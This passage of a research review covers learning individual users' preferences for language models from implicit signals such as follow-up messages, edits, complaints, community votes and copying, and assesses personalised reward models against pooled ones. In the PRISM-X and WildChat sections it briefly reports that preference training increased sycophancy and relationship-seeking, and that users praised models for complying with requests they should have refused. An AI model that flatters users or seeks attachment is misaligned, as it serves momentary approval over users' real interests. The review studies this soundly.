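| Papadopoulos and colleagues | The chooser's own | The chooser's own preference |
| IFLLM | The chooser's own | The chooser's own preference |

Only the last two studies could show that behaviour reveals which AI output a person prefers. Both found a modest effect, with 68% accuracy for images and about 61–64% for chatbot answers. POV Learning also used individual gaze, but asked people about captions rather than preferences.

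Neither study separates what is personal in the signal from what most people would do. The control missing from the POV Learning study would help here too. If another person's track for the same pair predicted someone's choices just as well, the signal would only reflect how people behave on average. The image data would allow this comparison, but IFLLM would need a new experiment because its workers asked their own questions and so read different answers.

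## What can be learned from ordinary conversations, edits and community behaviour?

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, but they often react to them. They ask for a shorter version, point out a mistake, copy a paragraph into a report or rewrite the draft themselves. Developers can record these reactions without a webcam or mouse tracking. The reactions come from the person who wrote the request and knows what the answer is for, which was not true of InstructGPT's raters.

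The usual argument for this kind of data is that only 1–3% of users ever press a feedback button. This figure also appears in the study of mouse movements, but its origin is weak. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes it from a guide that Tuomas Lounamaa published on a company blog in May 2024. tianpan.co's *Human Feedback Latency* (2026) gives the same range as a response rate, which could mean a share of answers instead of a share of users. The two can differ greatly. If 3% of users rated one in ten of the answers they received, and everyone used the chatbot equally, only 0.3% of answers would be rated. It is safe to say that few people rate answers, but no particular number is reliable.

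Estimates of how often people react in writing vary widely. Much of the research uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. GPT-4 labelled 12% of 88,920 WildChat conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They used a much broader definition that counts rephrasing a request or asking for clarification as negative feedback, although someone who asks for more detail may have been happy with the first answer.

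### How a user's next message becomes a training signal

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, observe that a language model can usually correct its answer once it has read the user's reply. Their method, SDPO, trains the model to behave as if it had known about the reply in advance, so they don't have to decide which messages count as feedback.

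The researchers first cut each conversation into overlapping pieces, each containing the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message. The model then goes over its existing answer twice without writing a new one. The first time, it sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also includes the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as guidance. For every word of the answer, the researchers compare the two probabilities:

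signal for a word = log(probability with the next message) − log(probability without it)

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. (Strictly, the calculation uses tokens, which can be parts of words.)

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that they asked for one word. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

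| Part of the answer | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| The comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "water" | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |

The comma gets the strongest penalty because the answer should have stopped there. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

The same calculation explains why unrelated messages have almost no effect. If a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the second question has no bearing on the email, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this only on example conversations, so it's unclear how reliably it holds across a whole log. They also found that a change of subject sometimes produced a weakly positive signal. Moving on often does indicate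 mild approval, but a user may also move on because they have given up.

The researchers argue theoretically that SDPO increases the user's own hidden reward. The argument assumes, among other things, that the model updates on the user's next message by Bayes' rule. That assumption doesn't fit the water example. The complaint is far more likely to follow the long answer than to follow a plain "YES", so under Bayes' rule the complaint should make the long answer more probable. In practice the model makes it less probable, because the prompt presents the message as guidance and the model follows it. The researchers call their assumptions idealised, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theoretical argument is.

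### Results on real conversations

The team trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback. They also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on a random WildChat sample of the same size.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
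| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The filtered conversations improved every score. The random ones gave smaller gains and slightly lowered two scores. The results have no margins of error, so some of the smallest changes may be chance. Among the other models, Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding, and the two versions of Olmo3-7B mostly improved by less than two points.

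GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so SDPO's gains might simply have come from learning from those answers. But training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers directly lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, which makes imitation an unlikely explanation.

These experiments pooled all users' conversations, so only when a new prompt resembled a user's earlier one could the finished model apply what that user had revealed.

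### Can a model adapt to one user in this way?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on one simulated user at a time. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. The larger model, prompted with the same profile, also served as the judge. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. This matched or exceeded the results of putting the user's profile directly in the prompt. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 interactions, the model soon changed its style to match.

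In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and introduced three preferences 500 interactions apart, including a dislike of filler praise. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones.

Real users would be harder to learn from. The simulated user was told to comment only on how well each answer fitted its profile, so nearly every message contained a clear and consistent signal. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy. A real user working on a spreadsheet might mention style once a week, and might want brevity for formulas but detail for explanations. The experiments show that SDPO can learn a stable preference when a user keeps stating it, but they don't show how much it could learn from an ordinary person's messages.

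### Learning from edits

An edit can be more precise than a complaint because it shows what the user wanted instead. If someone repeatedly replaces "I hope this finds you well" in drafted emails, the developer can see both the rejected opening and what the user wrote instead.

Ge Gao and colleagues developed PRELUDE, a method for writing assistants, in 2024. As Wang and colleagues describe it, PRELUDE leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate module to infer the user's underlying preferences from their edits. The module then guides what the assistant writes next. This is useful for individual alignment because a developer could keep different preferences for different writers without retraining the shared model. Other researchers have started from a few texts that a user wrote or corrected, and treated these as better than the model's own attempts.

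Edits are also ambiguous. A user who changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" may only be updating the date of a meeting. An unchanged paragraph might be exactly right, or the user might not have had time to fix it. A system that learns from edits has to separate lasting preferences from corrections that apply to a single document.

### Learning from dissatisfaction

DRIFT learns from users' complaints, which are more common than praise. It takes an answer that a real user was unhappy with and has the current model write a new one. The two answers form a DPO pair, with the new one preferred and the old one rejected. After each round of training, the improved model writes the next set of preferred answers. Nobody checks whether the new answers are better, so DRIFT depends on them usually being better.

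Wang and colleagues first briefly trained their models on 491 cases in which a user had gone from dissatisfied to satisfied after a revision. DRIFT then raised the smaller model's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, from 48.7 to 51.7, and the larger model's from 55.1 to 58.4. A rival method, which used answers that had satisfied users as the preferred ones, lowered both scores.

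It is less clear how much of the improvement came from users. The model normally saw the user's complaint and an instruction to improve when it wrote its new answers, but leaving these out made little difference. The researchers also ran DRIFT with rejected answers from UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplies the ratings, and the gains on WildBench were similar (2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger). Pairing an older, poor answer with a newer one may therefore account for much of the benefit, whoever identified the poor answer. A useful control would replace the answers users had complained about with randomly chosen answers from the same logs.

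The warm-up, which used only the 491 revisions, raised the smaller model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 39.7% to 42.1%. The best result after full DRIFT training on user complaints was 42.7%. A few hundred cases in which the same user rejected one answer and accepted another may be more useful for training than thousands of complaints that don't show what answer the user would have accepted.

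### When using the complaint makes a model worse

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They used GPT-4o mini to find negative feedback in two sets of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS (which comes from Chatbot Arena), and then to write new answers to the earlier requests. In one version the model received only the original request, and in the other it also received the rejected answer and the complaint.

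The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Source and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
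|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores on the short questions in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth. On the longer, harder questions, it lowered them every time, by up to 20 points. Both Vicuna models trained with complaints scored below the untrained Vicuna's 26.0 on WildBench.

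Focusing training on requests that had led to complaints didn't help on WildBench either. Models trained on randomly chosen requests, with answers written without any feedback, scored slightly or clearly better in all four cases. Most of the gain over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. The team also tried KTO, which encourages answers users praised and discourages those they criticised, without using their reasons. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both sets of logs.

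Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Training on past failures may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. WildBench requests are also more carefully specified, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

The training method makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. The new answer includes the label, but the model learns to produce it in response to the first request, which didn't mention a label. Over thousands of conversations, the model learns to add things that particular people wanted later. The researchers' comparison on LMSYS fits this explanation. A reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint higher in only 19% of pairs. When given the complaint too, it scored that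 answer higher in 48% of pairs, so even then the answer had no advantage.

Errors in finding the feedback probably added to the problem. On the fully labelled conversations, about 39% of the messages that GPT-4o mini flagged as feedback weren't feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the actual feedback. When a new question is mistaken for a complaint, rewriting the earlier answer to address it can make that answer worse.

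These results contradict SDPO's less directly than they seem to. SDPO adjusts the probabilities of words in the original answer, and changes them little when the next message is irrelevant, while Liu and colleagues trained models to copy entire new answers. The two teams also used different models and tests, and SDPO has no published result on WildBench. But SDPO shares the basic risk, because it also trains a model to satisfy a wish before the user has expressed it. This makes sense if the same user is likely to have the same wish again, but much less if the next request comes from someone else.

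### What a community accepts

A developer with too little data on individuals might learn from the groups they belong to. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) note that a question about weight loss calls for different replies in a medical forum, a support group and an academic discussion. They infer each community's norms from the replies its members post, engage with and leave in place.

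Their method represents the meaning of each reply as a point in space, so that similar replies lie close together. For a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and looks at where the replies to them lie. A candidate reply in a crowded area gets a high density score, and one in an empty area gets a low score:

density = average of e^(−distance² / 2σ²) over the earlier replies

σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. For example, replies could be placed on a scale from 0 (purely factual) to 10 (purely supportive), with σ equal to 1. In a support group, four earlier replies to similar posts are at 7, 8, 8 and 9. A warm reply at 8 has a density of 0.80, while a clinical reply at 3 has a density of about 0.0001. In a medical forum with earlier replies at 2, 3, 3 and 4, the two densities are reversed. The developer can then use the higher-density reply as the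 preferred one in a DPO pair, without asking anyone to rate it.

The researchers tested the scores on seven Reddit communities, using pairs of replies in which members' votes had favoured one. The favoured reply had the higher density in 57–72% of pairs, depending on the community. A reward model trained on human preferences identified the favoured reply in 65–80% of pairs. The density scores were less accurate, at 49–68%, when the researchers ignored the topic and compared each reply with a general sample from the community.

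The pool of earlier replies in this test included both those that had won past votes and those that had lost. The score therefore measures how typical a reply is of what people post, and "acceptance" may be too strong a word for it. Being typical is often a good sign, but an excellent reply that was unusual would score badly.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating-disorder support communities and for Russian-language groups that document conflict, where asking people to rate replies could be harmful or impractical. AI judges preferred these models' responses to those of models given ordinary training on the same communities' text in roughly 54–58% of comparisons, though the paper gives two different figures for one community. The researchers checked the judges against human experts on 200 examples.

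All of this recovers the context of a group rather than of an individual. The score depends on the post and the community, so two members who ask the same question get the same ranking of replies, even if one wants sympathy and the other wants facts. The scores also tended to be more accurate where members agreed more strongly (a correlation of 0.48), so they are least informative about the disagreements that individual alignment is meant to address.

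*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives preference data from published writing such as reviews and forum posts. A language model writes a question that each text would answer, then checks that the text contains enough information to answer it. The model being trained produces several answers, and a reward model scores them using the original text as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair.

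With 60,000 texts, this method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 35.9%. Ordinary DPO with the same reward model and 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback reached 26.6%. Giving the reward model the original text also raised its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by about 8 points on a test of 202 pairs.

It's debatable how much of this is preference. A post about repairing a bicycle contains facts as well as its author's idea of a good explanation, and the facts alone would help a reward model spot a wrong answer. The sources also included mathematical web pages and program code. A model that Tan and colleagues trained on Goodreads book reviews did better on questions about books than one trained on general texts, which shows that the method can adapt to a subject. They pooled the reviewers, so the result doesn't show that the method can adapt to a person,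 although using a prolific reviewer's posts would be an obvious way to test that.

### Who leaves traces?

Logs overrepresent people who use a system a lot and write back to it. Suppose ten people have 50 conversations each and 90 others have two each. The ten account for 500 of the 680 conversations, or 74%. If the developer trains on every conversation equally, a tenth of the users largely decide what the system learns. Long conversations have a similar effect, because each extra reply provides another training example. A developer who keeps user IDs can give each person equal weight, but this adds no information about people who leave no reactions.

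People's reasons for using a system also affect what the record contains. LMSYS users are often testing models, while WildChat users more often have a task of their own. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When they read examples, they saw users praise models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Praise is therefore a risky training signal, apart from any sycophancy it might encourage. In online communities, moderators and active members shape the record most. Gerard and Volkova point out that silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing to it, although a model trained on the community's posts would affect them too.

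Silence is especially hard to interpret. About 6,000 of the 20,000 WildFeedback conversations ended after a single answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave them out because there was no next message to learn from. Some of those users probably got what they needed, and others probably gave up.

Search companies have had the same difficulty with clicks. In *The Real, the Better* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a team at Baidu showed AI answers at the top of its search results and trained on about 100,000 records of how users responded. One version of the system used this score:

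score = (likes − dislikes) / (views + clicks)

Under this formula, people who see an answer and do nothing pull a well-liked answer's score towards zero. Human assessors rated this version no higher on user satisfaction than the models it started from, and sometimes lower. Another version described the users' behaviour to the model in words. When the team added it to ordinary RLHF, assessors preferred its answers in 19% of comparisons and the earlier model's in 6%, with the rest tied. The same kind of comparison judged by GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Both versions combined the behaviour of all users.

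ImplicitRM, a method from a different team, tries to correct for silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their example. They assume that a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is also in a situation where they would copy something. A missing copy can therefore mean that the user disliked the answer, had no use for a copy, or both. If p is the chance that the user likes the answer and t is the chance that they would copy one they liked, then

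chance that an uncopied answer was liked = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

An answer might start with a 60% chance of being liked. If it answers a factual question, where people usually copy answers they like (t = 0.9), that chance drops to 13% when the user doesn't copy it. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything (t = 0.2), it drops only to 55%. ImplicitRM estimates both t and the chance of being liked for every answer, and uses them to give uncopied answers partial credit.

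On UltraFeedback, the resulting reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% for one that treated every missing copy as a dislike. The best competing method explained 48%. But the researchers simulated the copying. They used a formula to decide which rated answers a user would have copied, so the method still needs a test on real logs.

Real logs would also make the two quantities harder to separate. If users copy a certain kind of answer 12% of the time, that could mean that 60% like it and a fifth of those copy it, or that 30% like it and two-fifths of those copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the method has estimated these chances correctly. The method also treats every copy as approval, although people copy faulty code to test it and bad answers to show their friends.

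ImplicitRM uses the request and the answer, but no information about the user, to estimate how likely the answer is to be copied. It can learn that people rarely copy small talk, but not that one person copies everything and another never does. Adding a user ID might help with frequent users, whose habits become visible over time. A developer could also ask a small random sample of people who seldom react whether the answer was what they needed, and compare their replies with what it had inferred from the logs.

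## Does training on one person's data beat training on everyone's?

Developers rarely have enough data to train a separate model for each user, so they share most of the model between users and adjust a small part of it to each person. To test whether the adjustment helps, researchers have to compare the personalized model with a single model trained on the same data pooled across users. An improvement over the original model is weak evidence, because new feedback usually improves a model even without personalization.

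### Ways to make a model personal

The simplest method puts a description of the user in the prompt, such as their age and job or a summary of their past conversations. Custom instructions and chat memory work this way, and the model itself stays the same for everyone.

Another method learns a user embedding, a set of numbers that represents one person. The model receives these numbers ahead of the prompt, as if they were a few extra words. Xinyu Li and others introduced a version of DPO for this purpose, called P-DPO, in 2024. Its loss has two terms:

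loss = −α log σ(gap with the person's embedding) − (1 − α) log σ(gap with a generic embedding)

The gap is the DPO score of the answer the person preferred minus the score of the one they rejected. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the gap into a probability, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose α is 0.5 and someone picks a blunt answer that most people would reject. The gap is 2 with that person's embedding, which gives a loss of 0.13, and −1 with the generic embedding, which gives a loss of 1.31. The weighted total is 0.72. Other people's choices stop the generic gap from rising much, so training stores the taste for bluntness mainly in this person's embedding. New users get the generic embedding. Each embedding is a weighted mix of components that all users share, which leaves fewer numbers to learn per person.

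Other methods personalise the reward model. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) learns a few scores that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person:

person's score for an answer = w₁ × shared score 1 + w₂ × shared score 2 + …

If the two shared scores measured detail and warmth, answer a might score 3 for detail and 0 for warmth, and answer b might score 1 and 2. Someone who weights detail at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2 would then rate answer a 2.4 and answer b 1.2. With the weights reversed, the ratings would be 0.6 and 1.8. In practice, the training procedure finds the shared scores, and they need not match any quality that has a name.

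*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula in its method, PReF, and describes two alternatives. PAL (pluralistic alignment) represents each person as an ideal point in a space of possible answers and scores an answer higher the closer it lies to that point. VPL (variational preference learning) uses a network to compress someone's past choices into a hidden vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input.

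### What returning PRISM participants preferred

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised models on the people whose data had trained them. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned, about two years after giving their original ratings. Each of them compared four models:

- the generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- the same model after ordinary DPO on all the PRISM ratings (the pooled model)
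- the same model after P-DPO on those ratings, with an embedding for each participant (the personalised model)
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Participants held four rounds of conversation: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and chose the best. They then talked with every model for at least two minutes, ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100. The site labelled the models "Model A" and so on, and shuffled their positions.

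The table gives participants' first choices and final ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds are the chance of choosing a model divided by the chance of not choosing it.

| Model | Share of first choices | Odds relative to the generic model | Rating relative to the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) |
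| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the other two. But the pooled model achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings without being tailored to the individual user. The remaining 1.46-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the final rankings of the two models did not differ significantly (p = 0.31). Participants also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. Compared with the generic model, they offered 43 cents more for the personalised model and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

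Even the 1.46 points may not all come from information about the individual. P-DPO also adds ten tokens and a second loss term, and either could change the model's behaviour for everyone. Giving participants a model with somebody else's embedding would separate these effects.

The poor result for prompting partly reflects what the prompt contained. Participants gave an average rating of 52 to a model prompted with only their demographics, and 59 to one prompted with a summary of their tastes that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data. The personalised model averaged 65, which implies a score of about 59 for the generic model. The summary seems to have made little difference, while demographics alone made the model worse. Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open models and hadn't optimised the prompts, so prompting probably works better in leading commercial systems.

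### Why people liked the fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning made answers longer. Opening answers averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the generic one and 262 from the prompted one. The odds that a participant would choose an answer rose by 57% with an extra 100 characters. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model still beat the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Much of the prompted model's disadvantage also disappeared, so participants may have disliked its short answers more than the attempt at personalisation.

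The team also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The second column below compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two. The third shows how ratings changed with each one-point increase in a trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
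| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Relationship-seeking here means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. If these associations are causal, greater specificity added about 2.2 points to the fine-tuned models' ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. Part of the improvement would then have come from qualities that people reward at the time but may not benefit from. The scores combine the pooled and personalised models, so they describe the effect of training on preferences in general and don't show that individual data makes a model more sycophantic.

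Behaviour was a poor guide to participants' stated preferences. Their ratings and subscription offers identified the same top model 72% of the time. Behavioural signals, such as which model they spoke to first or how much they wrote to it, matched their stated preferences only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

Participants were also much happier to be asked about their preferences than to have a system infer them. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combined usefulness, comfort and sense of control, they gave active methods, such as rating answers or stating preferences, an average of 74.2, compared with 52.5 for passive methods. Psychological characteristics and physiological responses, the category closest to eye tracking, were among the least acceptable. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but disliked the loss of control.

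### Looking for the personal part of a reward model

PRISM-X compares whole chatbots. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, examined the reward model instead and measured how much its personal part contributes. They start from LoRe's formula but split each person's weights in two:

person's weights = average weights for the population + that person's deviation

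Setting every deviation to zero leaves a pooled model. Any accuracy lost by doing so is the value of the personal part.

The main test used 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than PRISM offers. The existing reward model the team started from predicted 64% of held-out choices, and their new model predicted about 67%. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for the 37 participants with at least 250 comparisons. It also held when the team removed the penalty that keeps deviations small, so an overly strong penalty doesn't explain it.

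Adapting to new users didn't help either. The population weights alone correctly predicted 66.6% of choices by 60 people the model had never seen. Adjusting those weights for each person using five of their choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and using 50 choices gave 66.1%.

Because a null result could also come from a weak method, the team tested the method on artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. A single shared set of weights predicted 52% of their choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. The researchers also added an artificial taste to the real PRISM data by editing the numerical representations of the answers, so that half of the users favoured a certain quality and half disliked it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per user. The method can therefore detect strong personal tastes from small samples, but it could still miss weaker tastes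 or ones that don't fit a weighted sum. Even with the artificial users, it matched only about half to their own direction.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in LoRe's published code. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers. A model could therefore identify a person's choice from the punctuation alone. On corrected data, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. The LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected their reported figures. In the Community Alignment test, the corrected LoRe did worse than the reward model it started from because it memorised its training pairs. It fitted 99.5% of those but predicted only 61% of new ones.

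### What kind of information predicts a person's ratings?

Personal information is more useful for some tasks than for others. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro use each person's past ratings to write a value profile, a description of what that person seems to care about. They then trained a smaller model to predict people's new ratings from their demographics, their past ratings, or their value profiles, and measured how much each source reduced the model's errors.

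Past ratings were the most informative. Profiles kept over 70% of that information in the four largest datasets, although one of these, ValuePrism, uses abstract values such as rights and duties instead of human raters. The other three are DICES, which covers toxicity in chatbot conversations, a hate speech dataset, and a survey of American political opinion. Demographics added little except in the political survey, where they predicted answers better than the profiles did, which makes sense because they included political affiliation.

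People also fell into a few types. Sorting DICES raters into two groups kept 60% of the information in their past ratings, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. The two groups differed mainly in how much offensive language they tolerated, and each included people from different demographics. Eight groups were also enough for the political survey, but the hate speech ratings were harder to sort. Where such groups exist, a company could offer a few versions of a system and get most of the benefit of individual alignment. Sorensen and colleagues also tried their method on PRISM, but with about six comparisons per person, the results were too noisy to interpret.

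A good record of someone's past is useful only if a model can interpret it. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 test questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and another that avoided them. Human annotators checked the pairs, and the team had the weak answers rewritten.

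With no information about the user, the best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements. The hard part seems to be working out what the person wants now from their history.

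This benchmark doesn't test whether personal data predicts real choices, because the users never saw the two answers. On questions about society and culture, annotators also rated the answers intended to fit the user as more helpful, at 4.97 out of 5 compared with 4.30 for the others, so a model could often pick the right answer by its general quality.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave small reward models a user's past comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the labels so that every answer the user had liked was marked as rejected. About 86% of the models' correct predictions stayed the same, although the history now described someone with the opposite tastes. The models had apparently picked up what the user talked about, but not which answers the user preferred. Some personalised systems may therefore fail on real people even when the data contain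 a clear preference.

### Why simulated users flatter these methods

Many papers report much larger gains from personalisation, but usually on simulated users. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly by a pooled model and by each team's proposed personalised method.

| Study | Data | Users | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UF-P-2 | Simulated | 49.9 | 75.4 |
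| Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | Simulated | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | TL;DR summaries | Real | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM, 8-billion-parameter model | Real | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM, 3-billion-parameter model | Real | 56.6 | 60.2 |

The middle rows come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). Its method resembles LoRe but also estimates the uncertainty in what it infers about each person. The paper also tests three older methods on PRISM, and all scored close to the pooled model (VPL 59.2%, LoRe 60.0% and PAL 60.8%). The last two rows come from *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests its method on people absent from the training data.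 With the larger model, the method's lead over the pooled model was within the margin of error.

Personalized models do well in tests with simulated users partly because researchers give those users strong, simple tastes. In UF-P-2, each user judges answers by a particular quality, and the tastes conflict so evenly that a pooled model does no better than chance. For one of their datasets, Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated user two traits, such as a liking for concise answers, and had a language model choose answers based on those traits. A few choices reveal such a user's tastes, which never change with mood or subject.

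The design of the test can affect scores more than the training method does. Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used PersonalLLM, which simulates people by combining existing reward models in different proportions. Models of about the same size, trained on everyone's data, scored around 49% in one team's version and over 90% in the other's. Neither figure measures how much real users disagree.

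Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices from which the system learned their tastes, then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones on 15 more prompts. They preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4–76.6%). This is a good result from so few choices, but the experiment didn't include a model trained on everyone's choices for comparison. The system may have learned something that nearly all the volunteers liked, and in PRISM-X a change that suited everyone produced most of the gain.

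In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also tested simulation by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and preferences. On average, the simulated participants ranked the four models almost exactly as the real ones did, so simulation doesn't always exaggerate the benefit of personal data. The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o matched the real person's favourite model 32% of the time when it held its own conversations and 40% when it read the person's actual conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings identified their top-ranked model 69% of the time.

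The simulated participants behaved differently from real people. In their own conversations, they ranked the first model on the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, whereas real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. They discussed universal basic income and work-life balance, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. They also repeated phrases from their profiles and volunteered personal details, which makes it easier for a model to personalise its responses to them.

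When real users became more flattering, the models tended to flatter them more in the next turn, but when simulated users did, the models became slightly less sycophantic. A developer who tested only on simulated users could miss the mutual flattery that builds up with real ones. GPT-4o was an old model by the time of the study, and newer simulators that learn from real conversations may do better.

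### Why are the gains on real people so small?

More data per person may be necessary for personalization to help, but it doesn't seem to be enough, at least for methods that model each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared scores. Most PRISM participants had only about six conversations, and an earlier analysis of those ratings found that personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 points. But the Community Alignment participants had hundreds of comparisons each, and their personal weights still didn't help.

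Out-of-date profiles are a weaker explanation. Participants' daily use of AI rose from 5% to 32% between PRISM and PRISM-X, but their wishes changed much less. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of an ideal assistant, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Their tastes in actual answers may have changed more, and P-DPO had learned from the old ratings. But Eldagla and colleagues trained and tested on data from the same period and still found no benefit from personalisation, so ageing data can't be the main reason.

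PRISM's short answers from 2023 models could also have hidden people's tastes, because they left little room for differences in structure, depth or tone. Community Alignment partly addresses this because its designers deliberately varied the answers, and personal weights added nothing there either. None of these experiments tested the long reports and multi-step tasks that people now use AI for, where tastes may differ more.

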